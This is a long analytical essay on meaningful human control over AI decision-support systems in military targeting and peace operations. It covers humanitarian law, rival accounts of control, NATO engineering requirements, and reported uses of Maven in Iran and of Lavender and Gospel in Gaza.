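# Meaningful human control over AI decision support in military and peace operations

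## AI decision support and the idea of human control

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give people findings, predictions or recommendations, but does not act on them itself. Armed forces use such systems to identify possible targets, assess threats and plan attacks, and peace missions use related tools to anticipate violence. In each case, the decision formally remains with a person. For this to be more than a formality, human involvement must be informed, timely and powerful enough to shape the outcome and provide a basis for assigning responsibility for it. This is usually called meaningful human control.

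Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for autonomous weapons, which is partly why it is hard to apply to software that only advises.

### Systems that advise and systems that attack

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example that armies already own is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the Harpy as an example of a mobile weapon that needs no human approval of the specific target.

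The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision support system. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video. Nadibaidze writes in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that it now combines many kinds of data in one interface and highlights potential targets. Frank Whitworth, then director of the intelligence agency that took over the programme, called Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

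AI decision support can describe (this vehicle is an armoured one), predict (the enemy column will probably move north) or recommend (strike the vehicle with artillery). A recommendation to strike may amount to a target nomination, which is the proposal of a person, object or place for attack, before legal review and approval. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also includes decisions about whom to detain and for how long. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote, so the same input always gave the same answer. Current ones mostly match new data against patterns learned from examples, and their answers are probabilities, which are harder for a user to trace and check.

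*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest comparison of the two technologies. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support can be used in any of the four, though in 2025 its use in setting goals was still largely an aspiration.

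Autonomous weapons and decision support also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. If decision support software makes the same mistake, nothing happens until someone believes the output and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on ways to halt the weapon and on limits set in advance, such as permitted target types, area and duration. For decision support, the safeguard is the user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

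That arrangement is probably safer when it comes to a single error, but Blanchard and Bruun regard the influence of decision support on human judgement as in a sense the more complex and wide-ranging of the two. A tool that ranks targets affects which ones an analyst looks at. At the approval step, a named person must accept or reject a recommendation before anyone can act on it. By then, software may have filtered most of what that person knows about the case.

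The line between the categories is also less firm than the definitions suggest, because what a system counts as depends partly on its settings, its connections to weapons and the orders under which people use it. The American Patriot air defence missile has two modes that use the same hardware. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever appears on the screen.

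### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case for banning autonomous weapons, defines the three standard positions. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both with no human input.

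The terms used for weapons also apply fairly easily to other systems. A human in the loop means that nothing happens until a person approves it, and decision support has a human in the loop by definition.

The terms describe a person's position in the process, but not what the person can do from that position. As Human Rights Watch described it, Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, had a human in the loop because an operator had to give the command to fire, but the operator had to give it almost immediately for the interceptor to arrive in time. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, operators of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, had about half a second to veto the machine's choice, and few were willing to do so. The Iron Dome operator formally authorised fire and the C-RAM operator formally supervised it, but both had almost no time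 to think.

This may be tolerable for defence against an incoming rocket, since the target is a munition. Human Rights Watch nonetheless generalised from cases of thin supervision, and classed a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop had too little oversight to matter. By contrast, the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued the same month, used the term "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the policy. Neither scheme has a category for a person who must approve every attack and approves without thinking.

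### What attackers owe under the law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. Their essential elements also bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The third duty, precautions, applies throughout the operation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians,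 give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm excessive.

Software can help with all three. A commander has to assess information from all available sources, and a system that searches more of it, faster, may find the family in the building that a tired analyst would have missed. But the software's output is evidence for a legal judgement, not the judgement itself. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) describes a 2023 expert session at which Neil Davison of the Red Cross said that a system may detect that someone is carrying a weapon, or recognise the outline of a tank, but that this does not settle whether anyone may lawfully attack that person or tank at that moment. The answer depends on what the person is doing and who else is there.

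The ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations and be responsible for them, whatever tools they use. It accepts computer analysis as an ordinary part of military work, but thinks a commander who relied on a single system's output to decide that an object was a lawful target would probably not have met the duty to weigh the available information.

### How "meaningful human control" arose

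In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that described two ways of attacking. In the first, the aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise a strike. In the second, the aircraft fires based on sensor data without consulting anyone. The ministry called the move from the first to the second "only a small technical step", and thought the second could be entirely legal if the controlling system applied the legal principles properly. In March 2013 a defence minister assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

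Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty article on legal review of new weapons, compared the two statements. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that "human control" excluded almost nothing, because somebody sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. The NGO also did not accept the ministry's view that better software might solve the problems of distinction and proportionality. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. The NGO asked for a commitment to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three conditions. The operator and planners need adequate information, including why a person or system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable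 for what follows.

That same April, a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as reported in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By November, 117 states had agreed to hold expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons the following spring, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. At those talks, many governments welcomed the new phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion.

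UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It saw three differences between this phrase and talk of a human "in the loop": "control" is a more precise idea than a "loop", "meaningful" raises the question of the quality of that control, and the concept implicitly makes people responsible for the decisions in each attack. Many speakers soon dropped "over individual attacks", which left unclear what people were supposed to control. The remaining vagueness helped the phrase spread, and rival tests of what it requires have multiplied since.

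### Why decision support escaped the debate

The original idea of meaningful human control was not limited to weapons that fire by themselves. Article 36 (2015) told British parliamentarians that control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates in Geneva, derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second, which describes decision support at its worst, is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

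States agreed to use the UN talks to discuss weapons that attack without human intervention, which excludes software that advises a human, no matter how the human acts on its advice. Nadibaidze explains that decision support never became a formal topic of the talks because, in theory, people make the targeting decisions and the software only supports them. The talks have moved slowly. In November 2026 they produced a two-year mandate to draft a text, but states have yet to decide its legal force, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to decision support.

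Critics of the British doctrine note attacked the "small technical step" to a weapon that fires without human authorisation. Before that step, a machine finds the target and a supervisor authorises the strike. This arrangement was already close to decision support, and the ministry had treated it as no different from an attack by a manned aircraft, but there was little discussion of whether the supervisor could tell the machine's good reports from its bad ones.

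Some specialists doubt that "control" is the right word for decision support. At the session that Woodcock recorded, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska argued that the word suggests a person who judges independently and then steers the machine, when nobody can separate the software's influence from the user's. She also disliked that it reduces a matter of degree to yes or no. Davison defended the focus on control as an anchor for people's legal and ethical responsibilities in war. Klonowska is right that the two influences mix, but a person whose judgement is partly shaped by software can still have the knowledge, time and authority to change the result. The definition at the start of this section requires control in this more modest sense.

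### Peace operations

A peace operation is a mission, usually under a UN or regional mandate, that aims to keep or build peace and often to protect civilians. It may include soldiers, police and civilian staff. Its troops can use force in self-defence and, under many mandates, to protect people from attack. When peacekeepers take part in an armed conflict as combatants, the three duties of humanitarian law apply to them too. At other times, their mandate, their rules on the use of force and human rights law limit the force they can use.

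Few decisions in peace operations are about strikes, but many affect whether people live or die. Commanders choose which villages to patrol and where to station the force that responds to emergencies. Mission staff judge whether a report of gathering fighters is credible, whether a road is safe enough for an aid convoy, and whether to advise displaced families to stay in a camp or leave it. Soldiers at a checkpoint decide whether an approaching vehicle is a threat. Missions also detain people and pass information to national armies that may act on it violently.

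In peace operations, harm often comes from doing nothing. Requiring a person's approval before any action is a reasonable guard against a wrongful strike, but it does not protect a village when an analyst dismisses a correct warning or when the software ranks the village so low that nobody reads about it. Human control in these operations has to include the power to act without a recommendation as well as to refuse one.

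### Two questions about any human decision

A promise of human control can fail because the human's decision is only nominal, or because somebody withdraws the promise. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. At about the same time, British ministers said that they "currently" had no intention of building weapons that operate without human intervention. Such statements may be sincere, but they are provisional policies, which their author can relax through a new order, setting or contract without rebuilding the system. The alternative is a fixed design constraint, a requirement that engineers build the system around and that operators or commanders cannot waive during operations.

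The permanence of human control is separate from its quality. An army could build an approval step that no commander can switch off, and staff it with people who approve everything. It could also have careful, well-informed reviewers, then remove their role by changing the rules in the first bad week of a war. An assessment of any system that advises on the use of force or the safety of civilians therefore needs to establish both whether the human decision is real and whether the requirement for it is fixed or provisional.

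## What makes human control meaningful

Writers on military AI disagree about what is missing when a person simply approves whatever the software proposes. Some focus on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide. Others think that the commanders, engineers and lawyers who shaped the system months earlier matter more, and that a last-moment decision by an operator is not always necessary.

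### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its account of control from the debate on free will. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for their ordinary actions only if the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help an injured stranger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, software and interfaces behind a military decision as one such process, so their conditions apply to software that advises as well as to weapons.

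The first condition, tracking, is that the process must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Besides giving a correct answer, the process must be one that would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. For example, software that a commander uses to establish whether children are present at a target tracks their presence if it would report children when they are there and would not report them when they are not. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well failed this condition because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that works with probabilities can still meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough, and the account leaves that open.

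The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, think the system is better than it is. Tracing fails here, although nobody intends any misuse, because no single person both understands the system and expects to answer for its effects.

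That person need not be the one who approves the attack. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink, and a commander or designer can likewise be responsible for what a system does much later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view of the philosopher Peter Asaro and others that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They also doubt that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough. A procedure can require a general to assess a weapon's range, its ability to comply with the law, the robustness of its software and the training of its operators, but the general may still be unable to make that assessment.

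The user's position has been compared with that of a pilot, who ought to check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their job. Designers ought to make that check possible. An officer who takes over a targeting desk should therefore find out, before the first recommendation arrives, whether the decision-support software shows enough information to judge it.

An attack can be under meaningful human control in this sense and still be unlawful or immoral. If a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty of a crime. This account is more useful for identifying who is responsible for an attack than for protecting the people it might kill by mistake.

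### Control over advice when time is short

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the requirement of meaningful control from autonomous weapons to decision support. They are concerned that people keep the formal authority to decide but lose the time to use it, and examine two situations in which this can happen.

A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time people have to confirm that the attack is real and decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to give people more of that time by processing sensor data faster. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. The software's accuracy in tests is an average, which does not show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare false ones. Machine learning systems also make mistakes that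 a human observer would easily avoid, and their reasoning is hard to follow. Since one false alarm could lead to a nuclear strike, people would have to check every alarm, which could use up all the time the software had saved.

This argument is not based on measurements. If the software recognised a launch four minutes sooner and the check took three, the decision-maker would still gain a minute. But faster software does not shorten the check, which depends largely on whether independent evidence is available, such as data from a different kind of sensor.

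Their other case is the war in Gaza, where, according to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, superiors created the shortage of time. Unnamed Israeli sources told the outlets that AI systems produced potential targets far faster than staff had, and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. If these accounts are right, the remedy is different from that in the nuclear case, because a headquarters could usually allow 20 minutes for a review instead of 20 seconds, while nobody can slow down a missile.

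Amoroso and colleagues propose the same requirement for both situations, adapted from the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. Decision-makers must be able to check whether the software has read the sensor data correctly, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter the advice. In their view, the main reason to involve a person is as a fail-safe, to catch errors that the system cannot catch itself. A reviewer without the means to notice errors cannot do this, even if every attack requires the reviewer's signature.

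To make meaningful human control possible, Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process down at high-stakes decisions and flag moments when users are likely to rely too much on the software. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach scepticism as well as procedure, partly because users may accept advice selectively, when it confirms what they already believe. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty that requires all these measures. Their second choice is national doctrine and military manuals, which an army can change on its own.

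### What the person is there for

Most policy proposals rely on either "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", but both phrases can refer to many different arrangements. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that nobody can build an actionable policy on these phrases without first sorting out the arrangements, which she does by separating the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, policymakers must be explicit about why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they seek and what the policy governs.

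When an army adds a human reviewer to its targeting process, what the reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to catch mistaken identifications, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the software that made them. If the purpose is to have somebody answer for the attack, the reviewer needs the power to refuse it and a record of the reasons. Human involvement can mean approving each strike, having a commander set limits beforehand or auditing afterwards, and it can apply to a single recommendation, the model that produced it or the whole procedure. A rule that requires only "human judgement" permits any combination of these, even one in which a yearly audit is the only protection against mistaken strikes.

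The target of control also depends on what the software does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a critique of loose talk about military AI, separates intelligence processing from target nomination because they raise different difficulties. An analyst who can correct mislabelled images has some control over intelligence processing, but none over nominations if another team decides how the software ranks them.

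Davidovic's framework helps people to say what they want from human control. It does not tell them how much of it is enough.

### Control over the whole life of a system

Engineers need testable requirements for meaningful human control. A research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization worked on this problem for four years, and the organisation released the results in January 2026. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies control by whether it is exercised in real time or beforehand, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. The group found wide agreement that meaningful human control is necessary but differing views of what it entails, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It concluded that control depends on people, technology and organisations together,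 and needs attention throughout a system's life. The group's 17 suggested methods include design practices, measures of situational awareness and organisational training, as reported in GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

Two scientists at the British defence ministry's laboratory described the group's working ideas in an earlier conference paper. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give its definition of control as the "ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", whether to achieve an effect or to prevent one. They divide this ability into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

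- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change how the system behaves, in real time or through limits set in advance
- time to take in information, decide and intervene
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is
- the ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances

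The group also drafted sample requirements for engineers. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, make a decision and act on it. Each project team has to replace the words in brackets with a measurable value and then test it, probably with real users in a live or simulated setting. This improves on a general promise of control because a system can fail the test. But it also gives great power to whoever sets the value, and a team that puts speed above all else can set a very short time.

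Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may jam communications, a rocket may arrive too quickly, or there may be more systems than people can watch. People then have to exercise control earlier, by limiting the time, area and kinds of action. Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. This could easily happen with decision support that merges the output of several other programs that were tested only separately.

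### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace "control" with "command". They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that people specify in advance what an autonomous system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their own version on mission command, the approach that NATO and many Western armies officially follow. A commander states an operation's purpose, intended outcome and limits, and the subordinates, which in this version include machines, decide how to carry it out within those limits.

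Human control faces practical objections. Continuous supervision needs communication links that an enemy can attack, and waiting for a person's approval sacrifices the speed that armies want from AI. Armies also assign responsibility through command, so a model of control centred on the individual operator fits them badly.

The main example Hepworth and colleagues give is fictional. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, chooses one of the three routes it offers, and tells it to prefer concealment to speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the vehicle is already partway along. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, which seems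 reasonable for a stretcher case on a blocked road. The same sequence would look very different if the vehicle had exceeded a limit on whom it could attack, because later approval cannot undo a strike.

Hepworth and colleagues say the idea applies to all military AI. With decision support, a commander would delegate selection. The commander defines which objects are worth proposing and how much error is acceptable, and the software and staff work within those limits.

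They also dismiss the "accountability gap", the fear that nobody will be responsible for what an autonomous system does, because people always make the decisions that lead to its deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of programmers and commanders is a good reply. In that example, people make every decision that leads to deployment, but none of them both understands the system and expects to answer for it.

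### Whose control, and when

Amoroso and colleagues hold that the people who receive the advice must be able to judge it at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it enough for one suitable person in the chain to meet the tracing condition, even if that person made their decision long before. The NATO group divides the work of control among many people throughout the system's life, while Hepworth and colleagues give the central role to a commander who sets the limits before a mission begins.

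Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes, as Davidovic's framework would predict. An earlier decision may be enough to establish who is responsible, but to stop a mistaken attack, someone has to look at the current evidence. Limits set in advance cannot by themselves meet the legal duty to call off an attack on the wrong target. Decision support for attacks therefore needs control at both levels. People higher up have to create the conditions for a good decision, and at least one person with the power to stop the attack has to be able to judge the specific case.

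Earlier definitions of meaningful control, in Hepworth and colleagues' summary, share four elements: training and clear information, the means and time to intervene, tests that show the system to be predictable and reliable, and a framework for accountability. Reliability is a property of the software. What the deciding person needs comes down to five working conditions:

- Information. The person can see the evidence in this case, where it came from and how old it is, and some of it does not depend on the software's conclusion.
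- Time. The person can examine that evidence, ask a question and get an answer before the decision is due.
- Competence. The person knows the system's typical errors as well as its controls, and understands the local situation and the applicable rules.
- Authority to refuse. The person can reject or delay a recommendation without suffering for a reasonable refusal. In a peace operation, they can also act when the software has raised no alarm.
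- Answerability. The person knows that the decision is theirs, and an investigator could later establish what they knew and why they decided as they did.

Strength in one condition seldom makes up for weakness in another. An hour to decide is of little use to someone who has no information to review. The person deciding cannot create most of these conditions alone, because designers choose what appears on the screen, and commanders set the deadline and decide what happens to those who say no.

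### An officer with 90 seconds

In a hypothetical case, software flags a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher, and an officer has 90 seconds to approve or reject a strike. Her screen shows a score of 0.9, but none of the images, intercepted messages or reports the software based it on.

The information condition fails completely. Suppose the score is accurate, and 90 of every 100 vehicles with this score are launchers. The other ten are something else, perhaps farm lorries, and she cannot tell which ten they are. If she approves all 100 strikes, ten will hit the wrong vehicle. If she picks 50 at random, about five will. Her review can change the number of strikes but not the proportion that are mistaken. She could insist on a higher score, but the software could apply that rule without her.

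Ninety seconds might be enough for a trained officer with a clear video, but it is probably too short to find and question whoever holds the sources, so the time condition fails as well. She may be competent, but she can learn from her training only how often the software is wrong, not whether it is wrong now. She formally has the authority to refuse, but in practice that authority depends on how her superiors treat refusals and on whether the strike goes ahead if the 90 seconds run out.

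An operator who approves an AI recommendation because of a number on the screen is answerable only in form. The log contains her name, but that number is the only reason she could give an investigator. Boardman and McNeish call this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little or no real influence is there to absorb the blame.

This is not meaningful control by the standard of Amoroso and colleagues, whether the deadline comes from a launcher about to fire or from a superior who wants more targets. The officer would also do very badly on two of the NATO group's dimensions: understanding the situation and knowing where the system's information comes from.

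Meaningful human command is the account most likely to count the case as a form of control. A commander could have defined the targets, accepted a rate of error, used only certified software and told the officer to apply the policy. But Hepworth and colleagues expect a system's outputs to be explainable to the commander, so somebody above the officer would need to be able to understand how the system reached the score. The case could also satisfy tracking and tracing, but only under demanding conditions. The whole process would have to respond to the presence of launchers and civilians, not just to the outline of a lorry. Whoever chose the score and the deadline would have to understand the likely errors and accept responsibility for them.

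On either account, control belongs to people who exercised it before the vehicle appeared. The officer's approval adds almost nothing to that control, and an army that relied on her to prevent mistaken strikes would have no working safeguard at that point.

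## How AI recommendations reach a strike decision, and where they have gone wrong

Many people shape a recommendation before an officer gets 90 seconds to accept or reject it. Some choose where to point a satellite and how often, some label the pictures used to train the software, and others enter records into a database, perhaps ten years earlier.

American and NATO forces organise this work as a joint targeting cycle ("joint" because all the armed services share it). In the American version, a commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners compare the available weapons, the commander assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The six phases overlap, and staff often return to earlier ones. AI contributes most to the second phase, when staff turn raw data into nominated targets.

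### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the best example to study because the American military has used it on a large scale. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner in Project Maven but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the data firm Palantir took over. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status intended to secure its funding. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

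That war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks. Senior American officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said that AI had reduced work that usually takes hours or days to seconds. He added that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike and when, as Harding (2026) reported in *AI at war in Iran*.

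### One target, from sensor to assessment

Suppose Central Command is looking for rocket launchers, and one possible site is a warehouse on the edge of a town. This hypothetical example follows the usual steps for a "deliberate" target, meaning one that staff select in advance rather than one that turns up during a mission.

The process starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors, as well as written intelligence reports. Software can sort only the material that has been collected. People decided earlier which areas to cover regularly, so the newest picture of the warehouse may be a day old or several years old. The design of the interface determines whether the approver can easily find the date of the picture they see.

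Maven's most obvious contribution is combining separate sources. It can show a satellite picture, an intercepted call and an old database record on one map when they appear to concern the same building. Palantir built Maven on Gotham, a platform that police forces and companies also use, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

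But fusion can only combine sources that somebody has connected. Officials decided years ago which databases feed into which and who must keep them up to date. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the official American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The investigation also found that at least two intelligence databases have no link to MIDB, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The approver sees a single entry for the warehouse, with nothing to show that some records never reached it.

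In the next step, classification, image-recognition software sorts the objects in a picture into types, such as lorry, launcher or antenna. It learned these types from pictures that people had labelled, so it reproduces their choices about borderline cases, such as a lorry with long pipes on its back. Somebody also set the threshold at which the software flags an object as a launcher. A lower threshold finds more of the real launchers but also flags more lorries.

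Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are too old to describe the software that Central Command used in Iran, but they show how much accuracy can vary with conditions. The approver usually sees a label, perhaps with a score, but not the alternatives that the software ranked just below it.

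Image recognition also reveals little about what goes on inside a building. Albergotti's sources said the American military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed sites that analysts have already identified. The warehouse's stated purpose may therefore come straight from the database, where an analyst once entered it as a military depot.

At the nomination step, Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions. People have already chosen the ranking criteria and, in most cases, written the underlying entry. Specialised analysts designate buildings years ahead, with several layers of oversight. After that, an entry may not be reviewed again until somebody considers a strike, as a former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. A nomination can therefore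 combine a new ranking with ten-year-old information, and both look equally new on the screen. American doctrine includes an optional check called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a nomination.

Lawyers and collateral-damage specialists then review the nomination. The lawyers compare it with humanitarian law and the rules for the mission. The specialists estimate how many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure, given the weapon, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. Software can produce this estimate faster, but people have set the assumptions about who is usually in that type of building at that hour. People have also set the level of expected harm at which a more senior officer must approve the strike.

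Both reviews largely take the identity of the building as given. If the building is listed in the file as a military depot, a careful lawyer will conclude that it is a lawful target, and a careful specialist will count the neighbours but not the people inside. A wrong entry can therefore pass both reviews without either reviewer making a new mistake. The approver then receives a lawyer's agreement and a casualty estimate that both depend on that entry being correct.

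People higher up also decide how many staff are available to question the entry. A Pentagon programme that began in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians are and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

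A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or rejects the strike. The file typically contains a name, a category, a picture, a proposed weapon, the casualty estimate and the agreement of earlier reviewers. AI adds little new evidence at this stage, having mainly affected how quickly the file arrived and how many others are waiting. The approver can ask for a newer picture, but each earlier sign-off makes that seem less necessary, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

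Software may help plan the strike's route and timing. The legal duty to call off a mistaken attack continues until the weapon lands, but the chance to do so depends on which weapon the planners chose. A drone crew watching the warehouse may notice children in the yard. If the planners chose a cruise missile, which flies to coordinates, the last check that could stop the attack usually comes before launch.

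After a strike, analysts assess the damage. Defense One (2026) noted a Washington Post report that AI tools were also helping with this in Iran. Software can compare images from before and after a strike, but people decide what counts as success. If they check only whether the building collapsed, destroying the wrong warehouse counts as a success, the commander hears that the mission achieved its aim, and nobody corrects the entry. Reviewers could learn more from an assessment that also compared the actual civilian toll with the earlier estimate.

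Outside investigators have tried to make that comparison for Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, studied the early use of Maven's AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians, and found that harm increased after the AI was introduced. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time, but it does not support the claim that AI made targeting more accurate.

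### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known accounts of AI in targeting concern two Israeli systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender, according to the journalists who revealed it, marks individuals as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that software can predict a person's links to an organisation, or even their rank in it, from their contacts with others in the network.

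Little has been established about how the Israeli army has used Gospel and Lavender. The army has described Gospel as a tool for producing targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until early 2023, said in an interview that an AI system had once produced 100 targets in Gaza in a day, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year. Most of what the public knows about how staff used Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify exactly what role such software played in a particular use of force.

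The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent of the people belonged to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the software's lists without examining why it had marked each person. One officer reported the roughly 20-second review described in the previous section. Keating (2026), citing +972, writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions despite evidence of errors in up to 10 per cent of cases.

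These figures concern Lavender, not Gospel. The 10 per cent figure covers only people whom the software wrongly linked to an armed group. It does not include relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people whom the software had classified correctly, and it does not show whether each attack on an actual member was lawful.

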